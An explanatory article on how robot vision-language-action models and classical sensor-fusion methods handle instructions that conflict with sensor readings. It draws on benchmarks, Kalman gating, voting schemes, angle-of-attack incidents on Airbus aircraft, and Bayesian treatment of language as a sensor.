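# Conflicts between language instructions and sensor readings in robot foundation models

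## What counts as a conflict between an instruction and a sensor reading?

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that controls a robot. It takes in camera images, readings of the robot's own joints and an instruction in ordinary language, and it outputs motor commands. The term dates from 2023 and Google's RT-2, a model trained on web images and text and then adapted to control robot arms. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the field from RT-2 to systems that clean homes that were not in their training data.

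An instruction conflicts with sensor readings when the readings contradict one of its premises or show that carrying it out would be dangerous. A premise is something the person assumes about the room when giving the instruction, and it can be wrong. For example, they may ask for a bowl without knowing it is in the dishwasher, or ask the robot to shut a drawer that is already shut. Deciding what the robot does when there is a conflict is called arbitration.

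Suppose a kitchen robot's owner says, "Put the plastic bowl on the left burner, it is off," but the robot's thermal sensor indicates that the burner is hot. There are at least four possible explanations. The owner may be mistaken, and the burner is still on. The burner may be off but still hot enough to melt the bowl. The sensor may be faulty or picking up heat from a nearby pot. Or the owner may be standing across the counter and mean the burner on the robot's right. Each case calls for a different action, and the robot can't tell which one it is in from the instruction and the reading alone.

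### How a VLA model works

Kadam and Parsa write the model as a policy, a probability distribution over what to do next given what the robot has received:

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

Here $I_t$ stands for the camera images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ for the instruction, and $q_t$ for the robot's state, such as its joint angles and how far its gripper is open. The output $A_t$ is a chunk, which is a sequence of $H$ motor actions that the model predicts at once.

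The core of a robot foundation model is a transformer, a network that processes a sequence of tokens, each of which is a list of numbers. A vision encoder turns each camera image into a few hundred tokens, according to *Physical AI* (2026), and the sequences from several cameras are joined end to end. The instruction is also turned into tokens. Models differ in how they receive the robot's state. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes some that write it out as text (about 66 tokens in one common format), some that convert it directly into vectors for the transformer, and others that pass it only to the part that generates the actions. At each layer, the transformer uses attention to update every token with a mixture of the others. It computes the proportions of that mixture for each input from the tokens themselves,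 using the network's weights, which are numbers set during training.

For example, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name from Physical Intelligence that receives images from up to four cameras. A smaller network attached to the transformer starts from random noise and refines it, in five steps, into a chunk of 50 actions. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, then switches to a new chunk computed from newer images, and repeats this until the task ends. Most of the company's robots take 50 actions a second, so each chunk controls the arm for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, during which new images can't change its actions. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, call this a blind spot.

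Most robot foundation models have no explicit step that compares the instruction with the sensor readings. If the instruction mentions a white bowl and the camera shows a black one, both facts enter the same layers as numbers, and the model outputs a sequence of movements. Any arbitration between the two is learned and happens inside the trained weights. The usual training objective doesn't require a comparison either. Li and colleagues describe it as behaviour cloning, which adjusts the weights to make a human demonstrator's actions as probable as possible, given the observations and the instruction. A demonstrator can hardly act out an instruction whose premises are false, so ordinary demonstrations contain no conflict to learn from.

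Kadam and Parsa find that most models also receive only the current time step, though π0.7 can take up to six earlier frames per camera. A temperature jump of two hundred degrees between readings suggests a faulty sensor, but a model that receives only the current reading can't detect the jump.

Not all models go from input to motion in a single pass. Some write a subtask or a line of reasoning before they act, and that text could include a comparison of the instruction with the sensor reading. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, announced in October and November 2026, control robot arms by writing and running control code, as Kadam and Parsa note. That code could include an explicit check for conflicts, but Google has not published how the systems work.

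Thermal sensors are rarely used as inputs, but the burner example is plausible. In Safe-Night VLA, Li and colleagues fed thermal and depth images into a network pretrained on colour photographs and trained only the part that produces actions.

### Goal, premise and authority

The burner sentence contains a goal, some premises and a claim to authority. Only the premises are true or false in the way a sensor reading is.

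The goal is for the bowl to end up on the left burner, and no sensor reading can refute it. A camera image of the bowl still on the counter shows only that the task is not done yet. The premises are that there is a plastic bowl, that there is a left burner, and that the burner is off. The owner also assumes, without saying so, that a burner that is off will not melt plastic. A hot reading counts most directly against this last premise. It counts against "it is off" only to the extent that hot burners are usually on.

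Authority is the speaker's right to have an instruction carried out. The owner has it, a visiting child may not, and a voice from the television does not. A sensor can be accurate, but it has no authority. Authority and accuracy are easy to confuse because the person with the most authority in a kitchen often knows the most about it too. The owner may decide where the bowl goes, but that authority doesn't change whether the burner is hot.

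A goal and a premise can have the same grammatical form. *From Noise to Intent* (2026) lists the task "pick up the black bowl on the stove and place it on the plate", from a widely used set of simulated tests. "On the stove" is a premise and "on the plate" is the goal, though both use the same preposition. A checker that compared every phrase with the camera image would report a false statement in every unfinished task. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026), a benchmark of instructions with false premises, therefore counts a spatial relation as conflicting only if it has to hold before the robot starts.

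They also formally define a task as having a premise conflict when no feasible course of action satisfies the instruction's conditions, the facts of the initial scene and the physical constraints of the environment together. This works well for a benchmark, since the simulator stores the facts of the scene, but a robot has only sensor readings, which can be wrong. The definition also leaves out harm. For example, setting a plastic bowl on a hot burner is feasible but dangerous. Both gaps matter in a kitchen, so the wider notion of conflict has to include doubtful readings and dangerous results.

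### Kinds of conflict

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight categories of instructions that a robot should not simply carry out, and illustrates them with photographs from robotics datasets. Several of these categories overlap with the families of Hou and colleagues. The table draws on both and adds cases that neither covers.

| Case | Instruction | Situation | Conflict? |
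|---|---|---|---|
| Absent object or wrong attribute | "Pick up the white bowl" | The camera shows no bowl, or only a black one | Yes |
| False spatial relation | "Pick up the black bowl on the ramekin" | The bowl stands beside the ramekin | Yes |
| Physically impossible action | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | The cup is far too small | Yes |
| Goal already achieved | "Turn off the monitor" | The monitor is off | Yes, usually a harmless one |
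| Feasible but unusual | "Put the dishes in the trash" | Dishes and a trash bin are in view | No |
| True instruction, faulty sensor | "Put the plastic bowl on the left burner, it is off" | The burner is cold, but the sensor is stuck at a high value | Yes, and the instruction is right |
| Instruction made dangerous | The same sentence | The burner is off but still hot | Yes, because of the danger |

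The goal of an instruction may already be achieved, as when a robot is told to turn off a monitor that is already off. Doing nothing would satisfy the speaker, but a policy that has learned "turn off" as pressing a button will press it and turn the monitor on.

The table includes the unusual instruction because it resembles a conflict but isn't one. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on a task called "Reverse Bussing". In their training data, trash goes into the trash bin and dishes go into a bin for dirty tableware, but the test instruction swapped the two. Every object was present and every movement was possible, so a robot that put the dishes in their usual bin would have disobeyed a valid instruction, even if the result looked sensible. A good assistant might ask whether the speaker had misspoken, but it would be acting on a guess about the speaker, since no sensor reading contradicts the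 instruction. Any fair test of arbitration needs instructions of this kind as well as false ones, because with false ones alone, a robot that ignores its instructions would appear to be using good judgment.

The two burner rows are the hardest to separate, because the robot may receive the same sentence and the same high temperature reading in both. The difference is in the burner itself, and the robot needs further evidence to detect it, such as a second sensor, the position of the knob or a reading taken a minute later. Neither benchmark has a category for a faulty sensor. Hou and colleagues take the ground truth from the simulator. Yeke and colleagues had a language model describe each photograph and applied fixed rules to the description, so, as they acknowledge, an error in the description can carry over into the test.

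The last row also covers dangers other than heat. For example, a laboratory robot once refused an order to walk off a table.

Some of Yeke and colleagues' categories are not conflicts between an instruction and a sensor reading. "Move the wooden block to the edge of the table" is ambiguous when several blocks are there, and "Hand me my favorite drink" depends on a preference that a camera can't detect. These instructions are too underspecified for a sensor reading to contradict them. "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" contradicts itself, which a robot could detect without any sensor reading.

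### What the robot can do

Faced with the hot reading, the kitchen robot has seven options.

- It can obey, and put the bowl on the left burner.
- It can act on the perceived scene and let what it sees determine the task, for instance by setting the bowl on whichever burner is cool.
- It can reinterpret the instruction charitably, by working out what the owner most plausibly meant. If the owner faces the robot, "left" may mean the other burner.
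- It can look again: move the camera, take a second reading, or wait and see whether the temperature falls.
- It can ask the owner.
- It can refuse, and preferably give the reason.
- It can stop all motion.

Acting on the scene and reinterpreting the instruction charitably may produce the same movement, so an observer who sees the bowl land on the cool burner cannot tell which has happened. A charitable reading starts from the speaker's purpose and can fail by guessing that purpose wrongly, whereas a policy that acts on the scene may not have used the instruction at all.

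Refusing, asking and stopping are forms of abstention, which Yeke and colleagues define as withholding execution, including by admitting uncertainty or requesting clarification. Looking again only postpones the choice, but it is useful in the burner example. The robot should obey if the sensor is broken, refuse if the burner is on, and reinterpret the instruction if the owner meant the other side. A second look or a question lets the robot avoid guessing which of these is true. Both cause delay, however, and an owner who has to answer a question about every bowl will soon stop using the robot. Stopping is not always the cautious choice either, since an arm that freezes while holding plastic above a hot burner leaves the plastic over the heat.

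Many VLA models cannot make all seven responses. A model that outputs only motor actions cannot ask a question or refuse in words, and its movements are poor evidence of refusal. For example, a gripper that closes beside the bowl has failed at the task without declining it. Hou and colleagues therefore look for refusal only where the same model completes a matched task with true premises. They then check whether the model still heads for the original object, which the eight models they tested often did.

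### The LIBERO task suites

Most experiments on these questions use LIBERO, a simulated tabletop environment with a single robot arm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it to study how robots retain old skills while learning new ones, and researchers later adopted it as a general benchmark for VLA models. It contains 130 tasks, each with 50 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the simulated arm.

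Most of the published results come from four LIBERO suites of ten tasks each. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a black bowl on a plate, but the scene contains two identical bowls, and only a phrase such as "next to the cookie box" identifies the right one. In LIBERO-Object, it puts a named grocery item, such as the ketchup or the milk, in a basket. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their layout fixed and changes only the task, so the robot cannot infer the task from the opening image. *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) lists "Put the bowl on the stove" and "Turn on the stove" among the suite's instructions. LIBERO-Long, also known as LIBERO-10, combines steps in one instruction, such as "Turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it."

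Each task has a scene file that names the objects, their starting places and the goal, which is a set of logical conditions. If the task is to open the top drawer and put the bowl inside, a run counts as a success once the drawer is open and the bowl is in it. A standard evaluation gives a model 50 attempts at each of the 40 tasks, or 2,000 runs.

A model can score high on LIBERO while doing a good deal of replaying of recorded actions. *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) cites several models at around 97% and reports a score of 91.7% without training any policy. Its method finds the recorded moments most similar to the current one and blends the actions that followed them.

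The scene file makes conflicts easier to study. Hou and colleagues created 1,413 conflict cases by changing the instructions and leaving the scenes unchanged, so they knew exactly which premise was false in each case. However, the standard scoring rule is based only on where the objects end up, so a robot that correctly declined an impossible instruction would receive the same score as one that dropped a bowl.

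## How does conventional sensor fusion handle sensors that disagree?

Sensor fusion combines several measurements into one estimate of the world's state. Aircraft, railways and chemical plants relied on it long before robots took verbal instructions, and their engineers wrote explicit rules for handling contradictory readings. The main rules are short enough to work through by hand, using measurements of the kitchen burner as an example.

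### Weighting two readings

Suppose two thermal sensors measure the temperature of the left burner. Each has a known standard deviation, σ, which is the typical size of its random error, and a variance of σ². Sensor A reads 204°C with a σ of 4 degrees, and sensor B reads 209°C with a σ of 2 degrees. B is more precise, so its reading should count for more.

Give A's reading the weight $w$ and B's the weight $1-w$. If the two errors are unrelated, the variance of the weighted average is $w^2\sigma_A^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_B^2$. Setting the derivative to zero shows that this is smallest when $w = \sigma_B^2/(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)$, which amounts to weighting each reading by the inverse of its variance:

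$$\hat{x} = \frac{z_A/\sigma_A^2 + z_B/\sigma_B^2}{1/\sigma_A^2 + 1/\sigma_B^2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{1/\sigma_A^2 + 1/\sigma_B^2}$$

Here A gets a weight of 0.2 and B a weight of 0.8. The combined estimate is 208°C with a σ of about 1.8 degrees, which is more precise than either sensor alone.

If the burner is cold but sensor B is stuck at 209°C, the same formula combines that reading with sensor A's correct 22°C and gives about 172°C, which is 150 degrees too high. The formula for the variance doesn't contain the readings, so the stated σ is still 1.8 degrees, and whatever uses the estimate will treat it as precise. Weighting works for small random errors on either side of the truth. A stuck sensor's error is different, so the system has to find and exclude its reading before averaging.

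### Comparing a reading with a prediction

One way to find a bad reading is to predict what the sensor should show. A Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for tracking a changing quantity, does this at every step. It predicts the new state from the old one, then corrects the prediction with the new reading. The difference between reading and prediction is the innovation. In the notation of Or (2025), in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, the test for a bad reading uses three quantities:

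$$\nu = z - H\hat{x}^-, \qquad S = HP^-H^\top + R, \qquad Z = \nu^\top S^{-1}\nu$$

The filter predicts a state $\hat{x}^-$, and the matrix $H$ converts that state into the reading it should produce. The innovation, $z - H\hat{x}^-$, is the difference between the actual reading $z$ and the predicted one. It should have variance $S = HP^-H^T + R$, where $P^-$ is the variance of the prediction and $R$ is the variance of the sensor's noise. The statistic $Z$ is the squared innovation measured in units of $S$. If the filter's model is right and the errors are Gaussian, $Z$ follows a chi-squared distribution. The filter rejects a reading when $Z$ exceeds a chosen percentile of that distribution, a test engineers call a gate.

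For example, a burner is cooling after use. The filter predicts 180°C with a variance of 9, and the sensor's variance is 16, so $S$ is 25. When the measurement is a single number, 99% of valid readings give a $Z$ below 6.63.

- A reading of 188°C gives an innovation of 8 and a $Z$ of 64/25, or 2.56. The filter accepts it and moves its estimate to 182.9°C, which is the inverse-variance average of prediction and reading.
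- A reading of 380°C gives an innovation of 200 and a $Z$ of 1,600. The filter discards it and keeps the prediction.

For a single sensor, the gate limits how many standard deviations a reading may differ from the filter's prediction. Three is a common choice, according to nmayorov in *Robust EKF vs thresholds*. Some designs still use a suspicious reading but cap its innovation (its difference from the prediction). Fang, Haile and Wang (2018) proposed such a cap in *Robustifying the Kalman Filter against Measurement Outliers* because outliers can make an unprotected filter much less accurate.

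A gate will reject correct readings if the filter's prediction is wrong. For example, if someone switches the burner back on at full power, the true temperature can leave the predicted range. A gate can also accept faulty readings when the sensor's error grows slowly. Suppose the error grows by one degree with each reading. The filter corrects its estimate by 36% of each innovation, so the estimate follows the sensor's drift and the innovation settles at about 2.8 degrees. That gives a $Z$ of 0.3, so the gate never rejects the reading, however large the error becomes.

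Tuning can also make a gate too strict. Engineers often estimate a sensor's noise from the readings that the filter accepted, but the gate has already removed the largest innovations. With a 99% gate and one sensor, Or's formula implies that the accepted innovations have only about 92% of the true variance. An engineer who overlooks this will set the noise level too low, which narrows the gate and makes the filter reject more valid readings, even when the model of the burner is perfect.

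### Two channels, three channels and the voter

A second way to find a bad reading is to compare sensors with each other. Engineers call each separate path from a sensor to an output a channel. If one channel gives 22°C and another gives 209°C, at least one is faulty, but comparing the two can't show which. A robot is in much the same position when its only thermal sensor conflicts with its owner's statement that the burner is off.

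Two channels are still useful if the system has a response that is safe whichever channel is wrong. Knight and Leveson describe two examples in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. On the Airbus A310, two programs on separate processors controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a threshold for a set time, since the crew could fly and land without it. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signalling around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when they disagreed. On the Boeing 737, the pilots decide how to respond after the aircraft displays a warning, which appears when its two angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for at least ten seconds, according to Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)*. A kitchen robot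 has no response that is safe whichever channel is wrong, since even stopping isn't always safe.

With a third channel, a voter can locate a single fault. For yes-or-no signals, it outputs the value that at least two channels share. Measured values are harder to compare, because three working thermometers rarely show exactly the same number. Software has the same problem. In an earlier study with the task that Knight and Leveson later used, programs that did the same calculation in a different order got slightly different numbers, and some appeared to have failed.

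A mid-value voter sorts the readings from three sensors measuring the same quantity and outputs the middle one. From 22, 24 and 209°C it selects 24, where a plain average would give 85. If only one sensor is faulty, the output always lies within the range of the two good readings. When the faulty reading is the highest or lowest of the three, the voter outputs a good reading. When it falls between the good readings, the voter outputs the faulty one, but its error is no worse than the spread of the good readings. This holds regardless of how the sensor failed or how large its error is. More generally, the middle of $2f+1$ readings stays within the range of the good ones as long as no more than $f$ are faulty.

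### Marzullo's intervals

A mid-value voter outputs a number with no indication of how precise it is. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) replaces each reading with an interval that contains the true value whenever the sensor works. A thermometer that is accurate to 4 degrees and reads 22°C gives the interval from 18 to 26. Older readings need wider intervals. If the temperature can change by at most one degree a second, a reading three seconds old needs another three degrees on each side.

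The designer chooses $f$, the largest number of the $n$ sensors that may be wrong at the same time. At least $n-f$ sensors are then correct, and their intervals all contain the true value. The algorithm finds the smallest and largest values that lie in at least $n-f$ intervals and outputs the whole range between them.

If three sensors give the intervals 18 to 26, 20 to 30 and 205 to 213°C, and at most one is faulty, the result is 20 to 26°C, the range where at least two intervals overlap. The third interval doesn't overlap this range, so the third sensor is wrong.

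The method can't always identify the faulty sensor. Suppose the intervals are 18 to 26, 24 to 40 and 38 to 46. The first and last don't overlap, so one of those two sensors must be wrong, but the true value could be near 25 or near 39. Because the algorithm has to return a single interval, it returns 24 to 40, which includes values such as 30 that can't be right. This range shows how much uncertainty the disagreement leaves.

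Marzullo proved two kinds of guarantee. The first is that the result contains the true value if no more than $f$ sensors are wrong, for any $f$ smaller than $n$. That result may be too wide to be useful. For example, if two sensors read 18 to 26 and 205 to 213, and one of them could be faulty, the result is 18 to 213. The second guarantee limits the width of the result, and the number of sensors it requires depends on how they can fail.

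| How sensors can fail | Sensors needed for $f$ faults | For one fault | Guaranteed width of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system detects every failure | $f+1$ | 2 | No wider than the narrowest working sensor's interval |
| Wrong values, but the system can detect intervals that are too wide | $2f+1$ | 3 | No wider than the $(2f+1)$-th narrowest interval |
| Wrong values and intervals of any width | $3f+1$ | 4 | No wider than the $(2f+1)$-th narrowest correct interval |

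This example shows why the last row needs a fourth sensor. The burner is at 22°C, two working sensors give 18 to 22 and 22 to 26, and a broken one gives 0 to 400. Every value from 18 to 26 lies in at least two of the three intervals, so the result is 18 to 26, twice as wide as either correct interval. If a fourth sensor gives 20 to 24, a value must lie in three of the four intervals, and the result shrinks to 20 to 24.

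When the intervals have no width and there are at least $2f+1$ sensors, the method gives the same output as a majority voter. When the intervals do have width, the designer has to rewrite any rule that was meant for a single number. "Put the bowl down only if the burner is below 60°C" could mean that every value in the interval is below 60, or that at least one is. Marzullo discusses a pressure relief valve that must open above a certain limit, and would open it if any value in the interval exceeds that limit. The valve will sometimes open unnecessarily, but leaving it closed when the pressure is too high could cause an explosion. For the bowl, the same reasoning requires every value to be below 60.

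### What the methods assume

All of these methods compare measurements of the same quantity. An infrared sensor pointed at a pan and a probe inside the burner measure different temperatures, so they can differ by a hundred degrees while both work correctly. A known physical law can relate different quantities. Marzullo notes, for example, that a pressure gauge can serve as a thermometer for a gas in a closed vessel. Treating an instruction as one more sensor is difficult partly because no comparable law converts "it is off" into degrees.

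The designer must also know how large the sensors' errors are. Weighting and gating need variances, Marzullo's method needs error bounds, and a voter that checks for agreement needs a tolerance. The system rejects good sensors if these values are too small and misses faults if they are too large.

The third assumption is that channels fail independently. Mid-value voting tolerates one faulty channel out of three, so it relies on two simultaneous faults being very unlikely. If each channel is faulty one hour in a thousand and the faults are unrelated, a given pair is faulty together one hour in a million. That calculation does not hold for common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several channels together. Safety standards therefore require an estimate of the share of failures that have a common cause, known as the beta factor.

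### Two frozen sensors

On 27 November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, in southern France, killing all seven people on board. The crew were checking the aircraft's systems before returning it to its owner at the end of a lease. An A320 has three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle becomes too large. Sensors 1 and 2 jammed in level flight and stayed jammed for the rest of the flight, according to *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* by BEA, the French air accident investigator.

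According to the investigator's findings, reproduced in *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016), workers rinsed dust off the fuselage three days before the flight without covering the sensors, and water got into two of them. The water froze at cruising altitude, and within about two minutes both sensors had stuck, one at 4.2 degrees and the other at 3.8. Both were also vulnerable in the same way, because their heaters warm the vanes on the outside but not the interior of the housing, as the Flight Safety Foundation explains.

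Both angles were normal for cruising flight and nearly matched, so the monitoring system gave the crew no warning. About forty minutes later, the crew slowed the aircraft at around 3,000 feet to check the automatic stall protection. It never activated because it depends on the measured angle of attack, which was still normal for cruising flight. The stall warning sounded at 99 knots, 62 seconds before the recordings ended, and the investigators took this warning as evidence that sensor 3 was still working.

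The frozen sensors were one of several causes. The crew improvised a check that Airbus specifies at 14,000 feet, and they didn't correct the horizontal stabiliser, which had moved to its full nose-up position. They also missed a message on a cockpit display, which appeared because the aircraft had calculated its weight in two ways and the results differed. One calculation used the angle of attack, and the other used the take-off weight and the fuel burned. The second didn't depend on the three sensors, so ice couldn't affect it, and comparing the two weights revealed a fault that comparing the two frozen sensors could not.

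Satcom Guru's *737 AoA and Redundancy* (2019) treats the accident as proof of the flaw in majority rule among three sensors. An incident near Pamplona in November 2014 shows the flaw more directly, because the computers rejected the sensor that was working. BFU (2015), the German air accident investigator, reports that angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 of an Airbus A321 froze at about 4.5 degrees during the climb. The flight computers compared each of the three sensors' values with the mean of all three and rejected any that deviated too far. They used only sensors 1 and 2 to control the aircraft unless they had rejected one of them.

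The angle at which the stall protection activates falls as the aircraft speeds up. At 4.2 degrees, that angle was below the frozen reading, and once the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. About a minute after the autopilot went off, the computers rejected sensor 3 for deviating from the other two. The captain stopped the descent by pulling the control stick fully back, and the crew had to keep pulling for most of an hour. Then, on advice from technicians on the ground, they switched off one of the frozen channels, which disabled the protection, and they landed safely.

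Both aircraft had three sensors so that they could tolerate losing one. A US Department of Transportation directive has since required new flight-computer software for the A320 family. The software compares the sensors differently so that it better detects blocked ones, including several blocked at once.

### Independent programmers, shared mistakes

Better covers and heaters can deal with water in two housings, but channels can also share a design mistake. In the 1970s and 1980s, some computer scientists proposed protecting software with redundancy, as was done for hardware. In this approach, called N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run, and a voter chooses the majority output. The expected benefit depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

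Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

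Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

The students' programs shared faults because the students had found the same parts of the problem difficult. For instance, each program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. It could do so by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One of their programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The students had not copied from each other, since the shared faults that the researchers first examined all involved programs from both universities.

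Voting still reduced failures. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson report an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single versions and 0.00004 for groups of three with a voter, an improvement of about 17 times. If failures had been independent, the rate would have fallen to about 0.000001, an improvement of more than 600 times. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have greatly overestimated the system's safety.

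Critics, led by the computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis, argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the critics had never tested for independence in their own experiments. A NASA study of 20 programs, which used a process close to the one the critics recommended, did test for it and also found that the programs did not fail independently. This makes it hard to blame the effect on careless students. The original programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and covered a single problem, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other software.

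Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can establish that program versions fail independently at the very low failure rates the most critical systems require. N-version programming has nevertheless become popular again. Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and people have begun to experiment with them, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Versions from a single model share its training, so there is even less reason to assume that they fail independently than there was for versions written by students a continent apart.

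### A rule that engineers can check completely

On the A321, the computers rejected the sensor that deviated from the other two, as designed. The designers could have predicted this before the aircraft flew, because the rule is simple enough to analyse completely. A majority voter with three yes-or-no inputs has eight possible input combinations, and an engineer can write down the output for each. The analysis of the mid-value voter above needed only three cases, and Marzullo's proofs are a few pages long.

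Voting between sensor channels fails when two channels are wrong in the same way, because they always outvote a single correct one. Engineers know this in advance, so they can concentrate on keeping the channels independent, for example by heating the sensor housings or adding a comparison with fuel burned. After an accident, investigators can identify the assumption that failed, and the manufacturer can change the rule. A VLA model combines the same conflicting readings in its trained weights, so engineers cannot write out how it should handle each case.

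## Can an instruction be treated as one more sensor?

A robot can treat a sentence as a measurement if it has an estimate of how often people say that sentence in each state of the world. This estimate takes the place of a physical law, since none converts "it is off" into degrees. Roboticists have worked on this idea for more than a decade, mostly for searches in which a person tells a robot where something is. It works for what an instruction assumes about the world, but not for the goal the instruction sets.

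### Bayes' rule for a sentence

Let $x$ be the state of the world, $D$ the sentence and $z$ the sensor reading. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each state after both pieces of evidence:

$$P(x \mid D, z) \propto P(x)\,P(D \mid x)\,P(z \mid x)$$

The prior, $P(x)$, is the probability of state $x$ before any evidence. The likelihood of the reading, $P(z \mid x)$, is how often the sensor would give reading $z$ in that state. The likelihood of the sentence, $P(D \mid x)$, is how often the speaker would say $D$ in that state. Multiplying the two likelihoods assumes conditional independence, which means that once the state is fixed, the speaker's mistakes are unrelated to the sensor's.

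Suppose one burner in ten is hot when a robot approaches it, and that the owner is right about this 95% of the time, whether the burner is hot or cold. The sensor reads "hot" for 99% of hot burners and 2% of cold ones. The owner says the burner is off, and the sensor reads "hot".

$$P(\text{hot}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.05 \times 0.99}{0.1 \times 0.05 \times 0.99 + 0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.00495}{0.02205} \approx 22\%$$

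The sensor reading alone would give an 85% probability that the burner is hot. The owner's sentence lowers it to 22%, even though the sensor is wrong less often than the owner, because hot burners are rare to begin with. This calculation does not settle whether a 22% risk of melted plastic is acceptable.

The same calculation is easier to follow in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "hot" to the probability of "cold", because multiplication becomes addition. The prior contributes −2.2, the owner −2.9 and the sensor +3.9. The total is −1.2, which again gives a 22% probability of "hot".

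The likelihood has to describe what the speaker would say, which depends on more than whether they are well informed. A burner can be off and still be hot, but the 5% error rate treats "it is off" as a claim that the burner isn't hot. If owners say "it is off" for half of all hot burners, the probability that the burner is hot rises from 22% to 74%.

### From menus to learned likelihoods

Ahmed, Sample and colleagues (2011), in *Categorical Soft Data Fusion via Variational Bayesian Importance Sampling*, modelled human reports with a softmax function, which turns a set of scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the speaker chooses among $m$ phrases, the probability of phrase $j$ is

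$$P(D=j \mid x) = \frac{e^{w_j^\top x + b_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{m} e^{w_k^\top x + b_k}}$$

The numbers $w$ and $b$, which researchers fit to examples of people's descriptions, set the boundaries between phrases. In one of their examples, an object lies somewhere on an east–west line, and the phrases run from "far west" to "far east". The robot's prior puts the object 9 metres to the west, with a standard deviation of 2.8 metres, but the person says "near east". The updated estimate is 2.1 metres to the east, with a standard deviation of about 1 metre. The standard deviation is also about 1 metre when the message agrees with the prior, so, as with inverse-variance weighting, it does not reflect the disagreement.

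They also tried the method on a real robot that was looking for five traffic cones behind walls. A person who could see only a little of the area sent messages built from menus, such as "something is behind wall 2". The pair found all five cones in under 15 minutes in two trials and in 21 minutes in a third. The best search without messages found three in 20 minutes. The software reduced the weight of each positive message because it might refer to a different cone, so the person had to repeat messages until the robot's estimate moved. The person sent an average of 61 messages per trial.

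In *Closed-loop Bayesian Semantic Data Fusion for Collaborative Human-Autonomy Target Search*, Burks, Loefgren and colleagues (2018) let the robot choose which question to ask the person, such as whether the target was in front of a fern, based on how much the answer was likely to help the search.

Menus produce only statements of fact, but an instruction mixes facts with a goal. *Learning Models for Following Natural Language Directions in Unknown Environments* (Hemachandra, Duvallet and colleagues, 2015) separated the two. Given "go to the kitchen that is down the hallway", the software extracted the claim that there is a kitchen down a hallway. It combined this claim with laser and other readings to weight a set of candidate maps, and worked out the requested behaviour separately. A robotic wheelchair travelled an average of 12.6 metres to reach the kitchen when it used the claim, 24.9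 metres when it didn't, and 13.1 metres when it had a full map. The test covered one command in one building, with three to six runs per method.

Until recently, experts had to specify by hand how the meaning of a phrase like "near" depends on a building's shape. In *Spatial Language Likelihood Grounding Network for Bayesian Fusion of Human-Robot Observations*, Sitdhipol, Sukprasongdee and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to do this from map images. They had 56 online workers judge whether phrases fitted marked locations. On new maps, the network predicted such judgments as well as the experts' rules did on average, and its errors varied less. In 150 simulated searches, the robot needed an average of 2,021 steps with its camera alone, 1,804 with human messages alone and 1,054 with both.

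However, they discarded labels that were plainly wrong, and during the searches the interface showed the person the target's true position whenever a security camera had it in view. The network therefore learned how vague "near" is but not how often a speaker is mistaken, which matters more when an instruction conflicts with a sensor reading.

### The Language Sensor Model

The most developed version of the idea comes from Naveen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as a Sensor*. Their example is "I left my backpack on the table", said to a robot that has a map of the furniture but has not seen the backpack. If there are two tables, the sentence leaves open which one the speaker means and where on it the backpack lies. Their Language Sensor Model represents both uncertainties with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions:

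$$P(m \mid L) = \sum_i w_i \, \mathcal{N}(m;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

Here $m$ is the backpack's position and $L$ is the sentence. A large language model lists the possible interpretations and gives each a weight $w_i$. For each interpretation, a smaller trained network outputs a likely position $\mu_i$ and a covariance $\Sigma_i$, which describes how far from that position the backpack might be.

A second component, VL-Map, divides the room into small cubes and keeps a running score for each, which it converts into the probability that the cube contains the backpack. Every camera frame adds to the scores, and each sentence adds to them once. The calculation is the same as in the burner example, but done for thousands of cubes.

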